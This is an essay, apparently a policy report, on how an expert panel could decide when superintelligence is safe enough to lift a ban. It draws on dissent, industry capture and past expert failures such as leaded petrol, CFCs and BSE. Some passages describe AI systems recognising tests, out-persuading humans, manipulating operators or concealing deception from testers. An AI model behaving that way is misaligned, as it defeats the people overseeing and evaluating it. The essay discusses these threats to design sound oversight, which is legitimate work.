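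An organisation can also appoint opponents. OpenAI, for example, proposes having a member of another team write a dissenting report on each safety case. This guarantees that somebody looks for flaws even when everyone is enthusiastic. But *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* describes research from 2002 in which groups with genuine disagreement performed better than groups that used a devil's advocate. People seem to reason better about views they hold. A panel with ten worried experts should therefore let them write the opposing case. Panels should appoint opponents only when they have no real ones.

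Requiring an answer to dissenters' objections and publishing a minority report looks better than either a veto or a bare majority. A dissenter with a good argument could then delay a project, and other dissenters could still put their views on record.

### How cancer and drug panels vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, has long experience of reaching findings when experts disagree. Under the procedures in its *Preamble* (2019), it convenes working groups of scientists, chosen for their knowledge and for having no conflicting interests, and asks them for a "consensus evaluation". In practice this means broad agreement, and a majority can decide. In 2015, for example, a majority of the 22 experts considering processed meat judged the human evidence sufficient to show that it causes cancer, and the group classified it as carcinogenic.

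IARC's categories make a majority vote easier for dissenters to accept. A member who thinks the evidence falls short of "carcinogenic" may still agree to "probably carcinogenic", so the classification records some doubt. A panel on superintelligence could similarly grade a control method instead of voting only on whether it is safe.

The comparison fails in one important way, because IARC looks for hazards, while a body that certified superintelligence as safe would have to find that something is not hazardous. IARC's category for substances that are probably not carcinogenic only ever contained one chemical, caprolactam, and the agency abolished the category in 2019. Its remaining option for weak evidence is "not classifiable", which doesn't mean safe.

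When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants outside advice on a drug, including its safety, an advisory committee hears the evidence in public and votes on written questions. The members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow a senior colleague, and then explain their votes. The explanations show whether members who voted the same way did so for the same reason. The votes don't bind the agency, so the experts' judgement stays separate from the government's decision.

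The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how a government can bypass an expert committee's vote. In November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of the FDA's advisory committee said the main trial did not show that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The following June, the FDA approved it anyway, on the ground that it reduced protein deposits in the brain and would therefore probably help patients. The FDA had not put that question to the committee, and three members resigned.

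A law on superintelligence could forbid the government from lifting the ban on any ground that the panel hadn't considered. It might also publish the panel's reasons but keep individual votes secret. Drug advisers can return to their hospitals after an unpopular vote, but an AI researcher who voted against a project might later need a job or computing power from the company behind it.

### Honest doubt and manufactured doubt

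Rules that protect dissenters also protect people who object in bad faith, including those whom companies pay to spread doubt. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that none of the usual tests for excluding such people works. The most obvious test is whether a dissenter has a financial interest, and Furman describes their objection to it in a review also titled *The Fight against Doubt*. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. A ban on financial interests would have silenced both of them along with the tobacco industry's scientists.

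Motive is also hard to prove. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014) reject two tests based on conduct: whether dissenters respond to criticism and whether they share some standards with their opponents. A majority would usually be applying these tests to its own critics, and each side in a long dispute tends to think the other isn't listening.

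Miller tries to rescue the idea in a later paper, *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* He would discount dissent if it came from a politically illegitimate process (one driven by massive lobbying, for example), if accepting it would spread the risks of error unfairly, or if it relied on standards of evidence too loose or too rigged to mean anything. His example of rigged evidence involves a 2001 experiment on corn engineered to produce an insecticide. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that had eaten the corn were dead. In the next experiment the researcher, an industry employee, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

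Only the last of Miller's tests would be safe to give to a panel on superintelligence, because anyone can check whether a researcher fixed the length of an experiment in advance without guessing at the researcher's motives. Whether a process is legitimate or a risk is fair depends on politics, as Miller accepts, and a panel could use those grounds to dismiss objections it disliked. It would do better to ask which claim each objection challenges and what result would settle it, whoever made the objection. Someone who only wants delay will struggle to answer, or will keep changing the answer.

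De Melo-Martín and Intemann put more emphasis on trust. They argue that a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust mainstream scientists, and that attacking dissenters may make things worse. Their main example is South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism, consulted scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and delayed treatment, which caused about 330,000 avoidable deaths. Trust would be harder to earn on superintelligence, since many of the leading specialists work for the companies that want to build it.

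### Whether a warning should count for more

In the best-known cases of manufactured doubt, tobacco and climate change, the dissenters denied a danger. This might suggest that a panel should be suspicious of dissenters who offer reassurance and generous to those who warn of danger. The consequences of error also support this, because wrongly ignoring a warning about superintelligence could kill everyone, while wrongly heeding one would prolong a ban. Miller notes that the usual statistical convention accepts a finding of harm only if chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, which amounts to presuming a substance safe until someone shows otherwise. He thinks it is sometimes legitimate to relax that standard or reverse the presumption.

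South Africa is the counterexample, because the scientists Mbeki consulted were also warning of danger. They claimed that the drugs given to AIDS patients caused the illness. When the two sides disagree about which choice is dangerous, Miller recommends following the side whose view is more likely to rest on knowledge, judged by his three conditions. His test gives a clear answer on AIDS, where independent kinds of evidence supported the mainstream view, but it may give none on superintelligence if neither side has much evidence.

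A government should not give warnings extra weight when it combines the experts' estimates, because the risk threshold should already reflect how much worse one error would be than the other. If a legislature thought that wrongly lifting the ban would be 1,000 times worse than wrongly keeping it, it should lift the ban only when the risk was below about one in 1,000. Giving extra weight to worried experts as well would count the same consideration twice. In the earlier example, counting each of the ten worried experts double would raise the average from 2.1% to 3.7% without any new evidence.

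If one member of a 100-member panel describes a specific way a method could fail, certification should wait until someone has tested or answered the objection, even if the other 99 are satisfied. A member who thinks the majority is too pessimistic doesn't need a matching power to lift the ban early, but should be able to ask for a supervised experiment on a weaker system, with the majority stating in advance which result would change its mind.

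## Industry-affiliated experts, capture and gaming

Many of the people best able to answer a technical objection work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A government that keeps company scientists off its panel loses much of the relevant knowledge, but if it lets them vote, some will be voting on a decision that affects the value of their own shares.

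### What company scientists think

Scientists don't simply share their employer's opinion, or each other's. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 signatories at launch worked for companies building frontier models.

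*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some added comments, and colleagues disagreed with one another. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, thought superhuman AI was likely within ten years and that the means of controlling it were not on track. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, who had argued against the Statement, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

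Signing the letter required little sacrifice, though. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes. If a slowdown binds every company, no company loses its lead. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Voting to keep a ban in place would be harder for an employee than signing this letter.

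In September, company and university researchers jointly warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. The researchers included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The research organisation GovAI summarises their paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). They agreed that people could lose control of the resulting systems, but also that such an acceleration is far from certain. Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) lists what they thought might prevent it, including shortages of computing power and diminishing returns.

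Affiliation still matters on some questions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier companies. The academics may know less about what the newest systems can do, or company staff may be influenced by their employers' expectations. Either way, a panel without company scientists would probably worry less about explosive growth, which is not what most people would expect from excluding industry.

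An insider's warning is usually better evidence than an insider's reassurance, because the warning goes against the insider's financial interest. A warning can still serve that interest, since talk of dangerous power can impress investors and strict rules can hurt smaller rivals more. The September paper shows only that company scientists will join outsiders in describing a risk. A government lifting a ban would need company scientists to be reliable when they said the risk had gone.

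### What money does to findings

The best evidence on the link between industry funding and research findings comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared drug or medical device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

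Part of the gap could be innocent, because companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising. That does not easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies. Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who is getting the treatment). A company can influence the result earlier, by choosing the question or the comparison. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect such biases. A panel that checked only whether each AI safety experiment followed good procedure could miss them too.

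The evidence is weakest on whether sponsorship hides harm, the question most relevant to superintelligence. Only four papers covered it, and their combined estimate was so imprecise that sponsored studies might have been anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable findings on harms.

Tobacco companies went further and built their own research bodies. In 1954 they announced what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, often to respected scientists. Much of the work concerned the general biology of disease and not the effects of smoking, so the companies could keep saying that more research was needed. Their lawyers also chose some projects without going through the council's scientific board. (The makers of leaded petrol had dominated research on its dangers in a similar way.)

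In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared review articles on passive smoking by authors with and without ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. A legislature that counted every review would have found that 37% concluded passive smoking was not harmful, and a government could have used that figure to claim that experts were divided.

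The weedkiller glyphosate, on which expert bodies have disagreed, is a less clear-cut case. A review published in 2000 under the names of three outside scientists found no health risk to people and became one of the most cited papers on the chemical. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which an employee of Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing" and having outside scientists sign it. He recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal did not retract the review until November 2025, after two scholars complained, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

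The allegation remains in dispute. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, says the acknowledgements named its scientists, and the surviving author's college found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten work. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), an editorial signed by 66 scientists, some of them from Dow or the consultancy Exponent, calls for the journal to reverse the retraction. It points out that the editor identified no error in the science and that later reviews with more data agreed with the paper. Two of the reviews it cites are not very independent, since Helmut Greim, who led one, signed the editorial, and Gary Williams, who led the other, is an author on the retracted paper. Regulators' assessments, which it also cites, are better evidence.

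The conclusion of the 2000 review may therefore be correct even if Monsanto wrote the review. A panel on superintelligence should worry about the authors' limited access to data. They relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies because, their defenders say, the company could not legally give them its competitors' data. Reviewers of a control method could likewise end up reading one developer's files without knowing what other developers had found. Correcting the record also took 25 years, which would be far too long if a government had already lifted a ban based on such a review.

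There is much less research on company money in AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, which they compared to tobacco funding. They measured dependence on this money but not its effect on conclusions. No study seems to have tested whether funded researchers judge control methods more favourably, and evidence from drug trials is only a rough guide.

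Even a modest funding effect could change the result of a consensus test. Suppose that 60% of independent researchers think a control method is safe, and that company funding makes a favourable view 1.34 times as likely, as in the Cochrane review. About 80% of funded researchers would then approve. If two-thirds of the field had company funding, overall approval would be about 74%, enough to pass a 70% threshold that independent researchers alone would not meet.

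### When the maker certifies its own work

Regulators have faced this dilemma before. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command, based on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both flights crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the company did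 not tell the FAA about the test. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Congress responded in December 2020 by restricting what the FAA could delegate. The agency must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical system. This division of work makes sense for AI too. Company engineers could run tests and collect data, but the certifier should itself examine the assumption on which everything else depends. For superintelligence, that assumption is that results from weaker systems will hold for a much stronger one.

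### Gaming from both sides

Both sides could try to manipulate a lifting condition, as Finke warns, and they could use similar tactics.

| Tactic | To get the ban lifted | To keep the ban in place |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panel | Nominate researchers who hope to work for a developer | Nominate people who have already ruled out control |
| Funding the field | Pay for studies likely to favour a method | Pay only for studies that look for failures |
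| Changing the question | Ask about one system in one laboratory | Add unemployment and human dignity until nothing passes |
| Using the tests | Train the model until it passes | Write a harder test after every success |
| Withholding results | Keep failed experiments secret | Refuse to repeat a successful experiment |
| Exploiting incidents | Hide them or blame users | Provoke a permitted system into causing one |

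Safety researchers also depend on donors, many of whom fear AI. In the glyphosate dispute, Borgert and colleagues complained that the scholars who had exposed Monsanto's role took money from a fund linked to campaigns against industry. Rules that covered only company money would be easy to attack as one-sided, so the certifier should apply them to philanthropic grants too.

The simplest way to game a sound test is to withhold results. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time, a developer that trains 20 unsafe versions, each with an independent chance of passing, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one through. If it reports only that version, the panel will think it has seen strong evidence. To prevent this, developers would have to register every version and every test before testing begins. Medicine uses registries this way, though sponsors can still bias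 a trial's design, as *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (2013) points out.

Training to the test is harder to stop. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them, so some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars in ordinary traffic. The International AI Safety Report found that AI models have also become more likely to recognise tests. The panel could publish the kinds of test it will use but keep the exact tasks secret. It should also compare the results with how weaker systems behave in ordinary use.

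AI systems add a way of gaming the condition that tobacco lawyers never had, because they can write much of the evidence and may also be better than people at presenting it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., preprint, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Asking for money is very different from defending a technical argument before specialists, so the result does not show that a panel would be fooled. It does suggest that panel members should not decide by talking to the system they are judging. They could instead require short written claims, each linked to a test or proof that others can check, and have people who had not read the developer's arguments repeat the most important tests.

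### Who may vote, speak or look inside

Disclosure is the simplest protection. Everyone who advises or votes would list their shares, salaries, grants, free computing power and pending job offers, and the certifier would publish the list. But TranspariMED (2017), a group that campaigns for transparency in medical research, reported that journals often fail to enforce their rules on disclosing what a sponsor did. Even with a complete list, readers wouldn't know how far to discount someone's opinion. Monsanto's defenders can say that the 2000 review disclosed the company's help because its acknowledgements thanked the company's scientists, but the acknowledgements didn't mention any writing.

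Recusal, which keeps people with a financial interest out of the decision, is a stronger safeguard. It should cover former employees who still hold shares and academics whose laboratories depend on a developer's computing power. Too strict a rule could leave the panel with nobody who understands the system, and the findings of Field and colleagues suggest that it could also shift its views.

The cancer agency IARC admits experts who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest as "invited specialists". They can join the discussion, but they do not write about the cancer evidence or take part in the evaluation. A superintelligence panel could treat company scientists the same way.

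Witnesses also have to be free to speak. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who later signed the Statement, refused, and the company then dropped the practice. A law creating the panel should cancel such agreements for people who testify, and protect current employees from being dismissed for testifying.

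Public funding would reduce the field's dependence on companies, but governments may not want to match what companies spend. One alternative is shared funding. Carmakers and the government each pay about half the core budget of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, but neither controls its findings. In 2000 the institute confirmed studies linking fine particles to earlier deaths, a result that carmakers had little reason to want. AI developers could similarly pay a compulsory levy into a fund whose independent board decides what to study. Supporters of the ban would then have less reason to dismiss the results than if a company had paid for them directly.

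Funding is not enough if independent scientists cannot study the companies' systems. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments increasingly to keep their most capable research systems for internal use. The September paper suggested placing auditors inside the companies and requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do. The legal right of access that a panel would need should extend to independent scientists, who should also be free to publish negative results without the developer's permission, except for details that would help an attacker. Access would also create more experts outside the companies, which would gradually reduce the need to rely on industry-affiliated ones.

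Those experts could be captured in turn, since a developer might offer a successful auditor a much higher salary. Auditors and voting members should have to wait some years before joining a company they have judged, and the panel would have to pay them enough to accept this. None of these rules would protect the panel from a government that wanted superintelligence for itself, so some of the money, members and auditors would have to come from other countries, including a rival with good reason to look for mistakes.

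## When experts wrongly judged a new technology safe

A panel with no ties to any company can still make an honest mistake. Industry pressure explains much of what went wrong with tobacco and the 737 MAX, but scientists have also called technologies safe because they had not looked in the right place or for long enough. A government weighing a verdict on whether superintelligence is safe needs to know why those scientists were wrong, and whether their view was a real consensus or only an official opinion.

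### Seven months to study a slow poison

In the early 1920s, General Motors researchers found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Doctors already knew that lead builds up in the body. In October 1924, 20 months after the fuel went on sale, five workers died and 35 fell seriously ill at a New Jersey laboratory that made the additive, according to *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985). Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* counts seven deaths. New York City and several states banned the fuel, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

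Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, doubted that anyone could make it safe. Most of the public health experts disagreed and wanted overwhelming evidence of harm before a ban. Henderson thought the makers should have to prove the additive harmless, and the Statement's supporters would put the burden of proof in the same place.

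The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of seven, mostly university scientists. It tested 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided regulations controlled its use. The committee admitted that it had studied few people for a short time and warned that long exposure might cause chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the research, but the government did not. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, paid for the later studies, and its scientist Robert Kehoe continued to find no danger to the public.

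Of the cases here, this came closest to an informed majority in favour of going ahead. But most of those experts believed that nobody had proved harm, which is weaker than believing the fuel was safe. Some also had doubts they did not share in public. Rosner and Markowitz quote a confidential letter in which Frederick Flinn, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, said he was convinced there was "some hazard". Environmental Health News reports that Public Health Service staff called the committee's research "half baked" in internal memos. An anonymous poll might have found a much smaller majority than the conference.

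In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The committee could hardly have found this effect in children, because it had spent seven months examining working men.

### Pathways nobody tested

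Thomas Midgley, who led the work on the lead additive, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants. In 1930 he inhaled one in front of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right on both points, and other scientists had no reason to disagree. As late as 1973 James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard".

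The following year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases went. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The earlier agreement was probably real, and nobody dissented, but it concerned poisoning and fire, and nobody had studied what the gases did in the upper atmosphere.

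Scientists underestimated the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer even after they knew about the danger. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but in 1984 it projected a loss of only 2–4%. In 1985 British researchers reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by about 40%. The models behind the projections had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

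Thalidomide caused a kind of harm that its maker had not tested for. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, partly because even huge doses had not killed rodents in tests. It had not tested the drug on pregnant animals, and many doctors assumed that the placenta would protect a fetus. The claim that the drug was safe came from the manufacturer, not from a scientific consensus, and West German law did not yet require independent approval. In the United States, the drug reviewer Frances Kelsey was in effect a dissenter with the power to refuse approval, and she held up the drug. In late 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately linked the drug to babies born with malformed limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it.

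Testing thalidomide on pregnant rats might not have revealed that it causes birth defects, because rats are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or people are. Researchers who study superintelligence by testing weaker systems face a similar difficulty, because its dangerous effects may not occur in those systems.

### A bomb twice the expected size

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

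Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers understood the relevant physics but had left this reaction out of their model.

No one is known to have dissented, which is not surprising, because the calculations were secret and few people outside the project could check them. The agreement was within one team, and a closed laboratory that announced it had learned to control a superintelligence could offer the public no better assurance.

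### No evidence of harm

Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on the risks. None of its four members specialised in spongiform encephalopathies. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health. They relied largely on an analogy with scrapie, a similar sheep disease that people had apparently not caught despite eating sheep for centuries. They added that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

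Ministers repeated the report's conclusion but left out its warning. On 16 February, a week after receiving the report, the government told Parliament that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans" (Hansard, 1989). In April an MP asked whether ministers had assessed the hazard from cattle that were infected but did not yet look ill. The minister replied only with the working party's reassuring conclusion (Hansard, 1989).

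The report was an official opinion, and open disagreement soon followed. In 1990, for example, the microbiologist Richard Lacey called for the slaughter of infected herds. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, probably because of BSE. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported Southwood's evidence that, before the work began, the agriculture ministry's top official had hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. The official disputed this. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood later accused the ministry of an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice".

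An absence of cases is good evidence of safety only if a real danger would already have produced some. BSE-related disease takes years to develop in people, so Britain in 1989 would have had few or no recognised human cases whether or not beef was dangerous. Testers would also find no evidence of harm from an AI system that was hiding its intentions.

### Which error, and whose judgement

Each case has one main error, although the lead committee also had little evidence. The Antarctic forecasts failed because the model was wrong.

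| Main error | Case | How it might recur with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Untested pathway | CFCs, thalidomide | Testers check whether a system obeys its operators, but not whether it can manipulate them |
| Short time horizon | Leaded petrol | A system behaves well for months, then changes as it learns in use |
| Wrong model | Castle Bravo | A calculation omits one way for the system to copy itself |
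| Absence of evidence read as safety | BSE | Testers find no deception in a system able to conceal it |

In each of these cases, no broad group of independent specialists had studied the danger that mattered and agreed that it would not arise. Castle Bravo's designers were a closed team, Southwood's group had four members, and thalidomide had only its manufacturer's assurance. The committee on lead was independent but knew that its evidence was limited. These cases are therefore a stronger argument against trusting an official body's reassurance than against requiring a consensus.

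CFCs are a difficult case for supporters of the consensus condition. A poll of chemists in 1960 would probably have found overwhelming agreement that CFCs were safe, and the pollster would have had no way of knowing to ask about the ozone layer. The Statement's clause would be open to the same mistake if it required only agreement. It would be less vulnerable if experts had to list the ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and give their evidence on each. The list could still be incomplete, but outsiders could look for gaps.

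### Fears that did not come true

Famous failures are also a biased sample, because historians seldom write about technologies that experts called safe and that caused no trouble. Engineered crops are an exception, mainly because people still argue about them. If experts had approved 1,000 technologies and been badly wrong about five, their error rate would be 0.5%, but a history might discuss only those five. The failures also can't show how often experts catch dangerous technologies, since most of those they stop never become famous.

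Some frightening predictions have also turned out to be wrong, as the experts said they would. One was that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the Manhattan Project, later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. In 1946 three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculations that had settled the question.

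The report examined whether a fireball could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would keep spreading. The reaction could spread only if it released more energy than the hot air lost as radiation. Where data were lacking, the report assumed the most dangerous value, for example that every close encounter between two nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only 1.6 at the worst point. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations made further work highly desirable.

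Both this calculation and Castle Bravo's were done in secret at Los Alamos. The physicists who studied the atmosphere looked for the worst that could happen, whereas the bomb's designers tried to predict what would happen. A worst-case calculation leaves room for a moderate mistake in a way that a best estimate does not. Experts judging a superintelligence should therefore have to say whether they are giving a worst case or a best estimate.

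Some people feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) replied that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other astronomical bodies for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and those bodies still exist. The collider has run for most of the time since 2010 without harming anyone.

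At least four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the reviewers were never presented as independent, unlike the group that wrote an earlier safety study in 2003. New theoretical work had meanwhile weakened part of the 2003 argument, but the 2008 review reached the same conclusion. The conclusion may have been so well supported that it survived the loss of one argument, or CERN's physicists may have wanted to keep it and looked for another argument to support it. The cosmic-ray evidence favours the first explanation because it does not depend on any theory of black holes.

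However, the planet's survival is weaker evidence of expert reliability than it seems. If experts had been wrong to rule out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere or a particle collider destroying the Earth, nobody would be alive to record the mistake. The record of expert judgments about extinction risks is therefore biased towards success, because it cannot include errors that caused extinction, however common they might be.

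### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a way to allow for expert error without knowing what the error is. A safety report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but it is really giving the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

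The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000.

- If the argument is sound, the contribution is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or about one in a billion.
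- If the argument is flawed, the contribution is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the collider review, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. On the same assumptions about flaws, even a figure that small in the report would leave the total at one in a million.

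A one in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics papers may be more reliable, but an influential safety analysis for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

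The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that its safety case had ignored a selection effect. Observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival alone cannot show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, so the safety case's conclusion was still right.

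This example shows why the last term, the risk if the argument is flawed, matters so much. It is also the hardest to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and said the safety report should not be the last word. The collider went ahead. Its record since is reassuring but, for the reason just given, cannot show that they were wrong to question the report.

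Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. They acknowledge that their own paper could be mistaken. But even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion still becomes about one in ten million.

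The formula changes the estimate little while experts think the danger is substantial. If the argued risk is 10%, a small chance that the argument is flawed makes almost no difference. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny, so nobody needs the correction to justify concern today. The correction would matter when experts announced that the problem was solved and the risk negligible, which is when a government would consider lifting the ban.

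The table applies the formula to that moment. It assumes that the safety argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if a flaw means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe | Total risk if a flaw means a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 90 million | 1 in a million |

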